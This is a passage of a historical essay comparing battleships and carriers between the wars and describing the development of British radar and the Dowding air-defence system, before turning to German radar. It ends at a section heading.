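The table gives approximate figures for planes in service at four dates. The radius is about a third of the plane's listed range when carrying its weapon, since the crew also needed fuel to form up, search and find the carrier again.

| Date | Plane | Weapon | Radius | Top speed | Night and bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Blackburn Dart (British) | 1,500 lb torpedo | 100 miles | 107 mph | experimental night landings |
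| 1932 | Martin BM (American) | 1,000 lb bomb | 140 miles | 146 mph | attacks by day |
| 1937 | Douglas TBD (American) | 1,900 lb torpedo | 150 miles | 206 mph | attacks by day |
| 1940 | Fairey Swordfish (British) | 1,600 lb torpedo | 170 miles | 139 mph | night attacks, rough seas |
| 1940 | Nakajima B5N2 (Japanese) | 1,800 lb torpedo | 200 miles | 235 mph | mostly by day |

The Martin BM could release a 1,000-pound bomb in a steep dive, which solved half of the 1925 dilemma. A dive bomber's pilot aimed the whole plane at the ship and released the bomb at low altitude, and heavy guns could not track the plane as it dived. But the bomb still fell too slowly to get through the thickest decks.

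Nobody knew how many hits would sink a battleship, and the rules for the Newport war games show how widely guesses varied. The rules measured damage in 14-inch shell hits, and the 1931 edition gave a battleship a life of ten to twenty hits. Under the 1925 rules, a 1,000-pound bomb did as much damage above water as two shells, so five to ten bombs would sink a ship with that life. The 1931 rules counted four 1,500-pound bombs as one shell, which raised the number to between 40 and 80. In 1933 a 1,000-pound bomb counted as 0.58 of a shell, so sinking the ship would take about 17 to 34 bombs. The 1937 rules again counted the bomb as two shells and added some underwater damage.

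The 1937 rules also gave dive bombers a 16 percent chance of hitting a large ship, so about 31 to 63 of them would have had to reach the target to score five to ten hits. One of the new American carriers had about 36. By the navy's own figures, then, one or two carriers might sink a battleship in a single strike by 1937, at least in daylight and good weather. In 1932 the navy had far too few planes that could dive with a 1,000-pound bomb.

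The Naval War College's *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* (1937), a pamphlet for students at Newport, warned that any fleet near a hostile coast had to expect serious air attack, and that defenses had probably not improved faster than bombers. But it also calculated that 1,200 planes would be needed to carry as many large bombs in one flight as a single battleship carried shells. That comparison overstated the battleship's advantage, because most shells fired at long range miss and none can reach an enemy 100 miles away.

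### The evidence of the war, April 1940 to December 1941

The Norwegian campaign supported both sides of the argument. On 9 April 1940, German bombers attacked the British fleet at sea, sank a destroyer and hit the battleship Rodney with a bomb that failed to explode properly. The British commander then kept his heavy ships away from the southern Norwegian coast. The next day, British naval dive bombers flying from Orkney sank the cruiser Königsberg at its mooring in Bergen.

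On 8 June two German battleships, Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, came upon the carrier Glorious and two destroyers. Glorious had no scout planes in the air. The Germans sank all three ships, and more than 1,500 men died. The loss showed that guns could still sink a carrier that failed to keep a lookout, but it was poor evidence of how a carrier would fare with its planes out searching.

On the night of 11 November, 21 British planes attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto, 11 of them carrying torpedoes. The torpedo planes scored five hits on three battleships, half of Italy's battleships, and the British lost two planes. Two of the three ships returned to service within about seven months. Slow biplanes launched from 170 miles away had hit a defended harbor in the dark, so a fleet could not rely on darkness or a harbor for safety. However, the battleships were anchored and could not dodge the torpedoes.

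Bismarck was at sea and free to maneuver when carrier aircraft attacked it in May 1941. It sank the British battlecruiser Hood on 24 May, and that night nine Swordfish from the carrier Victorious hit it with one torpedo, which did little damage to its armored side. On 26 May, 15 more Swordfish took off from Ark Royal in a gale and scored at least two hits, one of which jammed the rudder. Bismarck's gunners shot down no planes in either attack. Two British battleships reached the crippled ship the next morning and wrecked it with gunfire. It sank after further torpedo hits and scuttling by its crew.

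The battle against Bismarck fitted British doctrine almost perfectly, since aircraft found and slowed the ship so that battleships could finish it off. But the battleships would not have caught Bismarck without the planes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Bismarck Lesson* (1981) criticizes the German navy for sending the ship out without a carrier. Admiral Erich Raeder, who led the navy, had dismissed carriers as gasoline tankers.

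The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December damaged all eight American battleships there and sank four, while the Japanese lost 29 planes. The American ships were at anchor, like the Italian ships at Taranto, but unlike Italy, the United States was at peace. The website Navy General Board puts the hit rate of the Japanese level bombers at 16 percent in the harbor, compared with almost zero against ships maneuvering at sea.

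Three days later, about 85 Japanese naval planes from bases in Indochina attacked the battleship Prince of Wales and the older battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya. Both ships were moving fast and firing back. Repulse dodged more than a dozen torpedoes before planes attacked it from both sides at once. An early hit on Prince of Wales knocked out much of its electrical power and with it many of its guns. Each ship took a bomb and probably four or five torpedoes, and both sank, killing 840 men. The Japanese lost three planes in the attack.

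Before Japanese aircraft sank the Prince of Wales and the Repulse in December 1941, no navy had lost a capital ship to aircraft alone in the open sea. Defenders of the battleship could still say that the two ships had no fighters overhead and only four destroyers with them. The blog Fire Direction Center (2021) compares this with an American carrier group of 1944, which had 13 destroyers and five cruisers to help protect it. The objection is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the case against the battleship, because a battleship that needed fighters to survive in daylight could go only where carriers or airfields could support it.

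### What the navies paid for

Orders for ships are better evidence of what the admirals expected than statements about the battleship. The treaties had stopped nearly all battleship building until the end of 1936, so keeping the battleship first had taken fairly few resources until then. After that, the navies had to choose how to divide new construction between battleships and carriers. The table counts battleships and large new carriers ordered from 1936 to the attack on Pearl Harbor, including ships later cancelled, and gives their approximate planned tonnage.

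| Country | Battleships | Tons | Carriers | Tons | Battleship tons per carrier ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 780,000 | 12 | 320,000 | 2.4 |
| Britain | 8–10 | 300,000–380,000 | 6 | 140,000 | 2.1–2.7 |
| Japan | 4 | 256,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 3.2 |

The Washington treaty had allowed each of these countries about 3.9 tons of capital ships for every ton of carriers. All three navies therefore moved toward carriers, but still put most of their tonnage into battleships. Tonnage understates spending on carriers because it leaves out the planes.

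American orders shifted suddenly toward carriers in mid-1940, which the total does not show. From 1936 to June 1940, the United States ordered ten battleships and hardly any carriers, partly because American law held carriers to the old treaty limit until 1938. France then fell, and in July Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized 385,000 more tons of capital ships, 200,000 tons of carriers and 15,000 naval aircraft. Between July and September the navy ordered seven battleships and eleven carriers. Carl Vinson, the congressman behind the act, told the House that the carrier was now the backbone of the navy.

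This was four months before Taranto, so the shift was not a response to aircraft disabling a battleship. It looks like a hedge by a country that could suddenly afford both battleships and carriers. The navy never started five of the seven battleships, because after 1941 it wanted the steel and shipyards for other things.

Putting battleships first was riskier for Japan because it could not afford large numbers of both battleships and carriers. It ordered four ships of the Yamato class, designed for 64,000 tons and armed with nine 18.1-inch guns, the largest on any warship. Its planners thought the Americans would not match them, since American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal. A few very powerful ships might then make up for Japan's smaller numbers. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later commanded the Japanese fleet, argued against the ships during planning. Each displaced as much as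 two and a half Shokaku-class carriers, and Yamato fired its main guns at enemy ships in only one battle. Japan completed one of the four as a carrier and scrapped another unfinished.

Some British critics thought the navy was neglecting anti-submarine warfare, not carriers. The naval writer Russell Grenfell warned in 1938 that the country was building too many battleships and heavy cruisers for European waters and too few small ships to fight submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981) quotes this warning and calls the failure to prepare for submarine warfare the Admiralty's greatest error.

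### Sound judgment or habit?

The battleship's defenders had a good argument for keeping it first. Its guns worked at night and in weather that kept planes on deck, and until December 1941 no air attack had sunk a battleship at sea. Other countries were building battleships too, and a navy that stopped would have had to rely on an untested weapon against them. Stopping would also have been hard to reverse, because a battleship ordered in 1937 took about four years to build. According to an essay republished by Weapons and Warfare, the battleship was still not obsolete when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

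There is also plenty of evidence that habit helped keep the battleship first. In 1919 Admiral William Benson, the professional head of the US Navy, said he could not conceive of any use the fleet would ever have for aircraft. *Aircraft and Naval Engagement*, a 1930 U.S. Naval Institute article, recommended taking heavy bombers and torpedo planes off the carriers to make room for fighters and scouts. This made sense if battleships were going to decide the battle, but it would also have kept the navy from testing that assumption. American Heritage even calls Pearl Harbor a disguised blessing that freed the navy from a mistaken strategy.

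In 1925 the battleship's defenders were right to put it first. A carrier could send a few slow planes about 100 miles, and those planes could not fight at night. The navy's mistake was not testing torpedoes properly, though the results would probably not have changed its plans for several years.

Naval planners were still right to put the battleship first in 1932, but by then they had less reason to rank the carrier so low. The 1930 exercise had shown that planes could already put a carrier out of action, even if they could not sink a battleship. The side that lost its carriers first would fight without scout planes or air cover, so the fight between carriers might decide much of the rest of the battle.

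The decision to order battleships in 1937 is the hardest to judge. Planes probably could not yet sink a well-defended battleship without great luck, but ships ordered that year would serve from 1941 into the 1960s, and the top speed of carrier attack planes had nearly doubled in twelve years. Britain had good reason to order some battleships, since Germany was building Bismarck and the North Atlantic has long nights and terrible weather. The United States could justify replacing ships that were twenty years old. Neither country had good reason to assume that the new ships would still be the center of the fleet when they were finished. Japan had the weakest case because its four giant battleships took up so much of its shipbuilding capacity.

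By the summer of 1940 it was reasonable to order both battleships and carriers, but no longer to plan on battleships operating without air cover. After the Taranto raid and the sinking of the Bismarck, sending two capital ships into range of strong enemy air forces without fighters was damaging conservatism. Jones defends the American admirals as people who weighed real risks with small budgets and little evidence about the next war. That is a good defense of what they bought but a weaker one of their plans, which still assigned carriers to support the battle line in 1941, even though changing the plans would have cost far less than building a different fleet.

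### What battleships did after 1941

In December 1942, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute wrote that the battleship's role in winning fleet battles had "practically vanished". He was nearly right. The encyclopedia article *Battleships in World War II* counts only two fights between battleships in the Pacific and three in the Atlantic during the war.

Those fights mostly took place when planes could do little. Washington sank the Japanese battleship Kirishima at night off Guadalcanal in November 1942, and Duke of York crippled Scharnhorst in the Arctic darkness of December 1943 before destroyers sank it with torpedoes. The rest of the time, battleships shelled beaches before landings, guarded convoys and protected carriers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Battleship Paid Dividends* (1946) notes that a modern American battleship carried about twenty 5-inch guns and 125 smaller ones to fire at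 aircraft. The ten fast battleships the United States completed cost about $1 billion.

The historian James FitzSimonds argues that battleships mattered much more than this. He says carrier planes alone sank very few of them, and only in 1944 and 1945, when the Americans had overwhelming numbers. Musashi, Yamato's sister ship, took about 19 torpedoes and 17 bombs before it sank in October 1944. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater of the Second World War* (2020) replies that planes could damage a battleship badly enough for others to sink it, and that battleships had virtually no ability to sink carriers. Glorious is a rare exception to the second point. FitzSimonds is persuasive about how tough battleships were, but a ship that couldn't reach the enemy's carriers could no longer control the sea around it, even if it could survive air attack.

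Hone's *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II* (2013) calls it a myth that carriers simply took the battleships' place after Pearl Harbor, because the navy's existing doctrine did not allow a straightforward exchange. Which ship would succeed also depended on equipment that hardly existed when the navies placed their orders. A work on tactics quoted in Isegoria's *The phenomenal shift in tactics during World War II took almost everyone by surprise* (2026) suggests that radar may have mattered most. Battleships might have been able to beat off air attacks if radar had directed heavy anti-aircraft guns better, and carriers might have been too vulnerable to use if it had been worse at giving warning and guiding fighters. An admiral choosing between the two ships in 1936 could not have known how well radar would do these jobs.

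## British radar and the Dowding air defense system

The British first developed radar to find bombers and later fitted it to ships. By the summer of 1940, a line of radar stations called Chain Home covered most of Britain's east and south coasts. Operators at the stations telephoned their reports to control rooms, where RAF officers chose which fighters to send up and told the pilots where to fly. Historians call this network the Dowding system, after Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command from 1936 to 1940. Parts of the network were older than radar, which is one reason historians still argue about who created it.

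### The map room at Horse Guards

On 13 June 1917 German Gotha bombers killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London. Judkins notes in *Sound and fury* that the defenders sent up 94 aircraft but only five crews saw the bombers. That summer the government put London's guns, searchlights and fighters under one commander, Major General Edward Ashmore. Telephone lines linked observers, sound locators and radio listening posts to Ashmore's headquarters at Horse Guards, where colored lights on a map showed the course of a raid. On 22 August a lightship off the Thames estuary reported ten Gothas by radio. This gave the gunners half an hour to get ready, and the defenders shot down three of the bombers.

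The Germans then switched to night raids. In three raids that autumn, the defenders flew 131 sorties against 49 raiders and shot down one. Results improved when fighters began to carry radio receivers, and the Germans lost six of about 30 bombers on 19 May 1918. By the end of the war, Ashmore had a large plotting table, on which staff moved wooden blocks to show each formation, and 25 local control rooms that copied the part of the map they needed. But the full system began operating only after the last German raid, so nobody had tested it in battle.

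Britain soon dismantled nearly all of this. As Jordan recounts in *Invented and Predicted Futures*, the country had no air defense for a few months in 1920. In 1922 newspapers began to worry about the French air force, and the next year the government approved a home force of 52 squadrons. Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, wanted only 13 of them to be fighter squadrons, because he thought an air force, like a team guarding its goal, couldn't win by defending alone. According to Alexander's *'Despised and Neglected'?*, his senior officers persuaded him to accept 17.

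These squadrons did fairly well in exercises. Fighters intercepted half of the raids in 1927, and in 1928 only 9 of 57 day raids evaded them. In 1931 they intercepted 83 percent of day raids and 46 percent of night raids. But an interception in an exercise meant only that the fighters had found the bombers, and nobody knew how many they would have shot down.

The plan also depended on bombers being slow. It placed the main fighter zone 35 miles inland so that fighters would have time to climb to 14,000 feet after observers on the coast saw a raid. A bomber takes 21 minutes to cover that distance at 100 miles an hour, but less than nine at 240. In the 1934 exercises, about 70 percent of the bombers reached their targets unhindered, even though the organizers had given the defenders extra information.

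### Listening for engines

The defenders could gain time only by detecting bombers over the sea. Since 1915 British researchers had experimented with concave mirrors, cut into chalk or cast in concrete, that focused engine noise on a listener or a microphone. The largest, finished in 1930 at Denge on the Kent coast, was a curved wall 200 feet long. In good conditions it could detect an aircraft about 30 miles away.

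Sound travels only about 12.7 miles a minute, so the noise of an engine 30 miles away takes 2.4 minutes to arrive, and the bomber keeps flying in the meantime. If the bomber covers *v* miles a minute, the warning in minutes is

30/*v* − 30/12.7.

This comes to 20 minutes at 80 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a Gotha, and five minutes at 240. The Hawker Fury, the RAF's fast-climbing fighter of 1931, needed almost eight minutes to reach 20,000 feet.

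Jordan writes that the acoustic mirrors detected every raid in the 1934 exercises, but that the warning time varied widely. The government stopped the program in 1935, when radar offered a better way to detect aircraft.

### A question about death rays

In November 1934 Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, persuaded his minister to set up a small committee of scientists on air defense. Its chairman was Henry Tizard, a chemist who had been a pilot in the First World War. Inventors kept telling the ministry that they could build a "death ray", and it had offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, but nobody claimed the money. In January 1935 Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether such a ray was possible.

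Watson-Watt disguised the question by asking his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit at a distance of five kilometers. Wilkins guessed the purpose at once, since eight pints is about as much blood as a person has.

A rough calculation shows why he thought it hopeless. Heating the water takes about 73,000 joules, or 120 watts for ten minutes. If the victim presents one square meter to the ray at a distance of five kilometers, a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions would need an output of about 38 billion watts, because its power would be spread over 314 million square meters. Focusing the beam would reduce the power needed, but not enough for engineers to build such a transmitter.

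Watson-Watt then asked what else they could offer. Wilkins remembered a 1932 Post Office report which mentioned that aircraft flying near a receiver made the signal fade in and out. A receiver needs only a tiny fraction of a watt, so an echo far too weak to harm a pilot might still reveal the aircraft. A bomber's wingspan was also about 25 meters, the right length to reflect 50-meter radio waves strongly.

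The Tizard Committee took up the idea at its first meeting, on 28 January. Dowding, then in charge of the RAF's research and supply, was impressed by the calculations but wanted a demonstration before he would pay for development. On 26 February Watson-Watt and Wilkins set up a receiver near a BBC transmitter at Daventry while a bomber flew past. The reflected waves visibly disturbed the signal on their screen when the bomber was as far as eight miles away, and Dowding released the money. The test was cheap because it used an existing transmitter. It showed that aircraft reflected enough energy to detect, but the equipment could not measure their distance.

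### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar station measures distance by sending out a short pulse of radio waves and timing the echo. The pulse travels to the aircraft and back at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2. An echo that takes 0.86 milliseconds comes from about 129 kilometers (80 miles) away. Watson-Watt's *British Radar in WW2* reproduces the first photograph of an aircraft's echo, from 24 July 1935. The team had arranged for one target plane that day and also detected others that happened to be nearby.

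Making the transmitter more powerful increases the range surprisingly little. If it sends out power *P* in all directions, each square meter at distance *R* receives *P*/(4π*R*²). An aircraft that reflects as much as an area *σ* scatters *Pσ*/(4π*R*²), and this spreads out again on the way back. Each square meter at the station therefore receives

*Pσ* / (16π²*R*⁴).

A radar's range is the greatest distance at which its receiver can detect an echo. Because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, range grows only with the fourth root of the transmitter's power. Doubling the power adds 19 percent to the range, and a station needs sixteen times the power to see twice as far. Real stations focus their waves somewhat, which increases the range but doesn't change this rule.

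Watson-Watt's team used long radio waves because powerful transmitters for them were already available. This got the stations working early but left them with serious weaknesses. *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946) gives their average range as about 80 miles, and nearly 200 in the best conditions. They usually measured distance to within a mile or so, but direction was less accurate. The stations sent radio waves over a wide arc of sea, and operators had to work out direction by comparing signals in different aerials. The result could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, which misplaces an aircraft 80 miles away by about 17 miles.

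The aerials faced the sea, so the stations could not follow a raid inland. They also could not tell British aircraft from German ones. They failed to detect aircraft below 1,000 feet because, at low angles, radio waves reflected off the sea largely cancel the direct ones. From November 1939 the RAF added smaller stations, called Chain Home Low, which could detect low-flying aircraft out to about 30 miles but could not measure height accurately.

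The RAF could accept a crude radar because it would still have had its observers and telephone lines if radar had failed. In the earlier formula, this means that *E*, the loss from a premature shift, was small. The government also built the chain in stages, beginning with five stations to cover the approaches to London.

### Trials without radar

Early warning was useful only if fighters could find the bombers in time. In July 1936, before the RAF had a working chain of radar stations, Tizard proposed trials to see how well a ground controller could steer fighters toward a moving target. The trials began at Biggin Hill airfield, south of London, on 5 August. Aircraft stood in for enemy bombers, and the controllers acted as if they were getting the bombers' positions from radar.

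Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* describes the results. In the first runs the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height and from a known starting point, and the fighters met them 26 times out of 28. In later runs the bombers could change course freely, and the controllers struggled to keep up because they had to work out a new course for the fighters each time. Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, who commanded the station, eventually put the calculating machines aside and judged the courses by eye.

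Tizard suggested a simple rule, known as the equal-angles method. The controller draws a line on the map from the fighters to the bombers. If the bombers' course is at 60 degrees to this line, the fighters fly at 60 degrees to it from the other end, so that the two courses meet. The line and the courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the meeting point together. If they start 40 miles apart, each group flies 20/cos 60° = 40 miles, which takes ten minutes at 240 miles an hour. Faster fighters arrive early and can wait. If the bombers turn, the controller draws a new triangle.

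By the end of 1936 more than 90 percent of interceptions succeeded when the bombers stayed at a known height, and about 60 percent when they changed height or the fighters arrived below them. By April 1937 controllers had brought fighters within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 trials, even though it was changing height, speed and course. Three miles was close enough on a clear day, but not at night.

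These trials were small, some were against slow biplanes, and the controllers did not yet have to deal with the errors of real radar. But the trials gave the RAF more than a year's head start in learning to control fighters from the ground, and showed that it needed a better way to track its own aircraft.

Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system* describes strong resistance to the trials from senior officers. The letters in Campbell's article suggest less resistance at the Air Ministry. Tizard met the deputy chief of the air staff on 13 July, and the next day Sholto Douglas, the director of staff duties, was arranging aircraft. Dowding, who had just taken over Fighter Command, complained mainly that nobody had told him enough about the plans.

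### From radar station to pilot

Radar stations often reported the same raid at different positions, and a busy day could produce more reports than anyone could use. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at his research station, Bawdsey, to work on this problem. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* credits the group with developing the "filter room" in close cooperation with the RAF. The RAF moved it to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, near London, in the autumn of 1938.

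When a raid approached in 1940, operators at each radar station that detected it telephoned its position to the filter room. Staff there put a counter on a large map for each report and worked out which counters belonged to the same formation. The stations measured distance more reliably than direction, so the staff could draw an arc around each of two stations and look for the raid where the arcs crossed. Officers from other RAF commands helped them rule out British aircraft. During 1940, more British planes also received a device that altered their radar echoes in a recognizable way.

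The filter room then telephoned the raid's track to Fighter Command's operations room and to the groups and sectors concerned. Each group covered a large region, and No. 11 Group, under Keith Park, defended London and the southeast. The group commander decided which sector should meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector controller, at one of the main airfields, chose the squadrons and guided them to the enemy. After the raid crossed the coast, Observer Corps volunteers followed it by eye and ear.

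The controller could see the fighters on the same map. One plane in a formation automatically sent a radio signal for 15 seconds of every minute, and two or three ground stations took bearings on it. The controller gave pilots short orders such as "Vector 230", which told them to fly a course of 230 degrees. "Angels 18" meant 18,000 feet until the Germans worked out the code. Dowding then made it mean 21,000 feet, and a few German formations that dived on a British patrol found other fighters attacking them from above.

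The example in the table assumes that bombers flying at 200 miles an hour appear on radar 80 miles out, that officers need two minutes to identify them and decide what to do, and that a squadron takes 13 minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. Campbell gives the delay between radar and the sector table as 90 seconds, and squadrons at "readiness" had five minutes to take off.

| Event | Minutes since detection | Bombers' distance from the coast |
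|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the raid | 0 | 80 miles |
| Raid appears on the sector's table | 1.5 | 75 miles |
| Controller orders the squadron up | 3.5 | 68 miles |
| Squadron takes off | 8.5 | 52 miles |
| Squadron reaches 20,000 feet | 21.5 | 8 miles |
| Bombers cross the coast | 24 | 0 |

The fighters are ready with two and a half minutes to spare. An acoustic mirror with a range of 30 miles would give less than seven minutes' warning of the same raid, and the bombers would be 50 miles inland, about the distance from the Sussex coast to London, before the fighters reached altitude.

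The margin was often smaller in practice, because bombers could cross the Strait of Dover in about six minutes. Park's squadrons depended on radar detecting German formations as they gathered over France. When the controllers got too little warning, they had to keep fighters on patrol, which wore out pilots and engines.

### Exercises and a false alarm

The RAF's 1938 air exercises went badly. When Bomber Command flew mock raids on Britain from 11 August 1939, No. 11 Group called the radar reports consistently first-rate, and Dowding wrote that his command had tracked and intercepted daylight raids easily and regularly. But a few weeks earlier, radar operators still couldn't tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones at 60 miles, a problem discussed at an Air Ministry conference.

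On 6 September, three days after Britain declared war, this weakness led to a pilot's death. A false report of enemy aircraft sent Hurricane fighters up from North Weald, northeast of London. According to the usual explanation, a fault at a radar station made aircraft behind it appear to be out at sea, so each squadron that took off looked like another group of raiders. Spitfires from Hornchurch then mistook two Hurricanes for Germans and shot them down, killing Montague Hulton-Harrop. Pilots called it the Battle of Barking Creek. The August exercises had not shown how quickly one error could spread through a network its users trusted.

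Dowding himself did not trust radar completely. In March 1940 he called it "very capricious and unreliable" but better than nothing.

### The test of 1940

In the Battle of Britain, between July and October 1940, Fighter Command lost about 1,000 aircraft and the Germans lost about 1,900. Wartime publicity suggested that the fighters found the enemy about nine times in ten. In his official report, Dowding claimed only that the system produced interceptions "in a good percentage of occasions by day". He wrote that nothing else could have given the warnings that radar gave.

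The system worked well on 15 August, when the Germans sent two large raids to northern England, apparently believing that the fighters there had moved south. They lost so many bombers that they did not repeat the attempt. The radar chain also survived attack. Bombs badly damaged three stations in the south, but the RAF repaired the worst of the damage in about a month.

Radar estimates of a formation's size could be wrong by 300 or 400 percent. Radar also missed some very high raids or reported them too late, so Park's group had to keep patrols in the air. Dowding admitted that this defeated the purpose of a system meant to keep fighters on the ground until they were needed. The southwest also had too few airfields and control rooms. Dowding had asked for more in February 1940, but the Air Ministry did not approve them until 8 May, and they were still incomplete when the Germans began to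 attack from French airfields.

The times in the table also limited tactics. Some officers wanted to meet the Germans with large formations, which took longer to assemble. In the second half of October, Park's group called in ten large formations from the airfield at Duxford. Nine found no German aircraft, and the tenth shot down one German fighter.

Detection at low altitude remained weak. Dowding struggled to stop planes that flew in low to lay mines. In 1941 German bombers attacked ships off the east coast from as low as 50 feet, where even Chain Home Low was of little use.

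The night defenses failed almost completely in 1940. Campbell cites an estimate of 6,135 German night sorties in September, during which British fighters destroyed four bombers. On the night of 14 November, Fighter Command flew 125 sorties and shot down no aircraft, while the Germans wrecked much of Coventry and killed about 550 people.

In the dark, a pilot could not search the last three miles by eye. Some fighters carried a small radar, but The London Gazette (1948) explains that its range never exceeded the aircraft's height and was at most about three and a half miles. Someone on the ground still had to guide the fighter to within that range, and the Observer Corps could not track unseen bombers accurately enough. In 1941 the RAF began using new ground radars that showed the bomber and the fighter on the same map-like screen. With these and better night fighters, the defenders shot down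 65 aircraft in the first week of May 1941, compared with two in all of January.

Trials had shown by 1937 that controllers could guide fighters only to within about three miles of a target, so Fighter Command was far better prepared for raids by day than by night. At a meeting in April 1937, officers were still reluctant to begin night trials because of the extra difficulties, although Dowding suggested a small number.

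### Who created the system?

Posen, as Alexander summarizes him, argues that civilian intervention drove the innovation. In this account, the RAF had done almost nothing useful about radar before 1934, politicians then imposed a defensive strategy on it, and Dowding was an outsider who opposed its preference for bombers. Rosen and the historian John Ferris argue instead that the RAF had steadily developed air defense since 1923. Alexander agrees with them, as does Jordan in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*. By contrast, The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* argues that Britain had little reason to innovate between the Locarno treaty of 1925 and the German threat of 1934.

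The documents support Posen on funding and fighter numbers. In 1934 Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, wrote that he did not see "any necessity for increasing the number of fighter squadrons" beyond 17. That year Neville Chamberlain, then in charge of the Treasury, led the cabinet in approving a plan for 28. In 1937 Inskip's review gave fighters priority over heavy bombers, largely because fighters were cheaper.

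But politicians did not design the network. The map tables, Observer Corps and exercises existed before 1934, and the RAF had begun work in 1928 on the radio method it later used to track its own fighters. Tizard also visited the RAF's home defense headquarters in October 1934, before his committee existed, to discuss electrical methods of detection. Dowding was also an insider, having sat on the Air Council since 1930. Rosen and Ferris are right about the organization that received the radar reports, but less convincing about radar itself, which came from government scientists, and about the RAF's leaders, several of whom put bombers first.

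Ferris also thinks this long preparation made the Battle of Britain a walkover. But Dowding called the situation "critical in the extreme", and his report gives good reasons. Although the system used fighters efficiently, by September he was short of trained pilots and had to leave some squadrons with only five or six so that those around London could keep fighting.

Katharine Campbell argues that historians have overlooked her father, Sholto Douglas. The letters she cites show that he arranged the Biggin Hill trials, chaired a committee on radar for all three services from 1938, and pushed hard for radar in night fighters. Watson-Watt later said that, apart from the specialists, Douglas had probably done more than any other RAF officer to make radar an effective weapon. This is good evidence that Douglas was important, especially to night defense, but the trials were Tizard's idea, and Dowding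 ran the command that joined the parts together. In his own report, Dowding named Raymund Hart, a signals officer, as largely responsible for the details of the filter room.

Dowding and Douglas disagreed most clearly about the central filter room. In the autumn of 1940, Douglas wanted each group to filter its own radar reports to save time at night. Dowding replied that this would be wasteful and would not help. Staff calculated that a group doing all the work on one table would need a table measuring 50 by 60 feet. Douglas replaced Dowding in November, and by the following May he had come to think the central room worked quite well. The RAF split it up anyway, finishing in September 1941, according to The Gazette.

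## Why Germany and Japan made less of radar

While Dowding and Douglas argued about where the RAF should filter its radar reports, the German air force, the Luftwaffe, had no filter room. Yet the best German radar sets of 1939 were more precise than Chain Home and much easier to move. Japanese engineers had detected aircraft by radio in 1936, and American engineers in 1930, but neither country had an air defense that could make good use of radar when they went to war in December 1941.

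### Kühnhold, GEMA and the navy's radar

German radar began in the navy. Rudolf Kühnhold, the scientific director of its communications laboratory at Kiel, was using sound echoes to find objects under water, and in 1933 he tried the same idea above water with radio waves. His first transmitter produced a tenth of a watt, according to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, and he got no echo from metal objects. He then asked Telefunken, a large radio company, to take over the work. Wilhelm Runge, who ran its receiver laboratory, refused because he thought the idea was utopian.

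In 1934 a new firm called GEMA took on the project. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, says Kühnhold founded the firm himself. But Routledge, which published a history of GEMA, names two Berlin engineers, Paul-Günther Erbslöh and Hans-Karl von Willisen, as the founders. That October the firm got a clear echo from a test boat more than seven miles away and, by chance, also detected an aircraft. Its engineers then switched to short pulses.

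In September 1935, seven months after the Daventry test in Britain, Admiral Raeder watched a GEMA radar set find a training ship. According to Hepcke's *The Radar War*, the set had a range of five miles and gave the ship's direction to within two degrees. In April 1936 the navy decided to fit all its cruisers and battleships with a version called Seetakt, which could detect a large ship at 9 to 12 miles.

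The air-warning set came from a lucky accident. In February 1936 GEMA tested a longer-wavelength set with a badly aligned aerial. The operators missed a ship nine miles away but detected an aircraft at 17 miles. GEMA lengthened the wavelength again, to 2.4 meters, and developed the set that the Luftwaffe later called Freya.

### Freya compared with Chain Home

The table gives approximate figures for 1939.

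| Set | Wavelength | Typical range | Height | Aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home (British) | 12 m | aircraft at 80 miles | rough estimate | fixed, on tall towers |
| Freya (German) | 2.4 m | aircraft at 55–95 miles | no | turned toward the target |
| Würzburg (German) | 54 cm | aircraft at 20 miles | yes | steerable dish |
| Seetakt (German) | 80 cm | ships at 9–12 miles | no | turned with the ship's rangefinder |

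Freya's main advantage came from its shorter wavelength. The width of a radio beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. Hepcke gives Freya a beam about 30 degrees (0.52 radians) wide, which at a wavelength of 2.4 meters needs an aerial 2.4/0.52 = 4.6 meters across. At Chain Home's wavelength, the same beam would need an aerial 23 meters across. Freya's aerial was small enough for the Germans to put on a movable mount and turn until the echo was strongest, whereas Chain Home's aerials hung on fixed towers 80 meters high.

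Würzburg came from Telefunken, where Runge had changed his mind by 1935. The next year he had a set that could locate an aircraft three miles away to within 50 meters. Hepcke writes that Ernst Udet, a senior Luftwaffe general, and the officials in charge of anti-aircraft guns showed no interest, and that the Luftwaffe authorized development only in the autumn of 1938. Hitler saw the finished set in July 1939, and three months later, after the war had begun, the Luftwaffe ordered 5,000.

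The British had more stations, however, with 18 or 19 in Chain Home in September 1939, when Germany had seven Freyas ready for air surveillance. German researchers had also worked on much shorter wavelengths, which would allow smaller aerials and sharper beams. But they lacked a powerful enough transmitter and enough engineers, and in January 1939 the authorities told them to concentrate on longer waves. British and American teams made the shorter wavelengths practical in 1940 and 1941.

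### What the Luftwaffe knew

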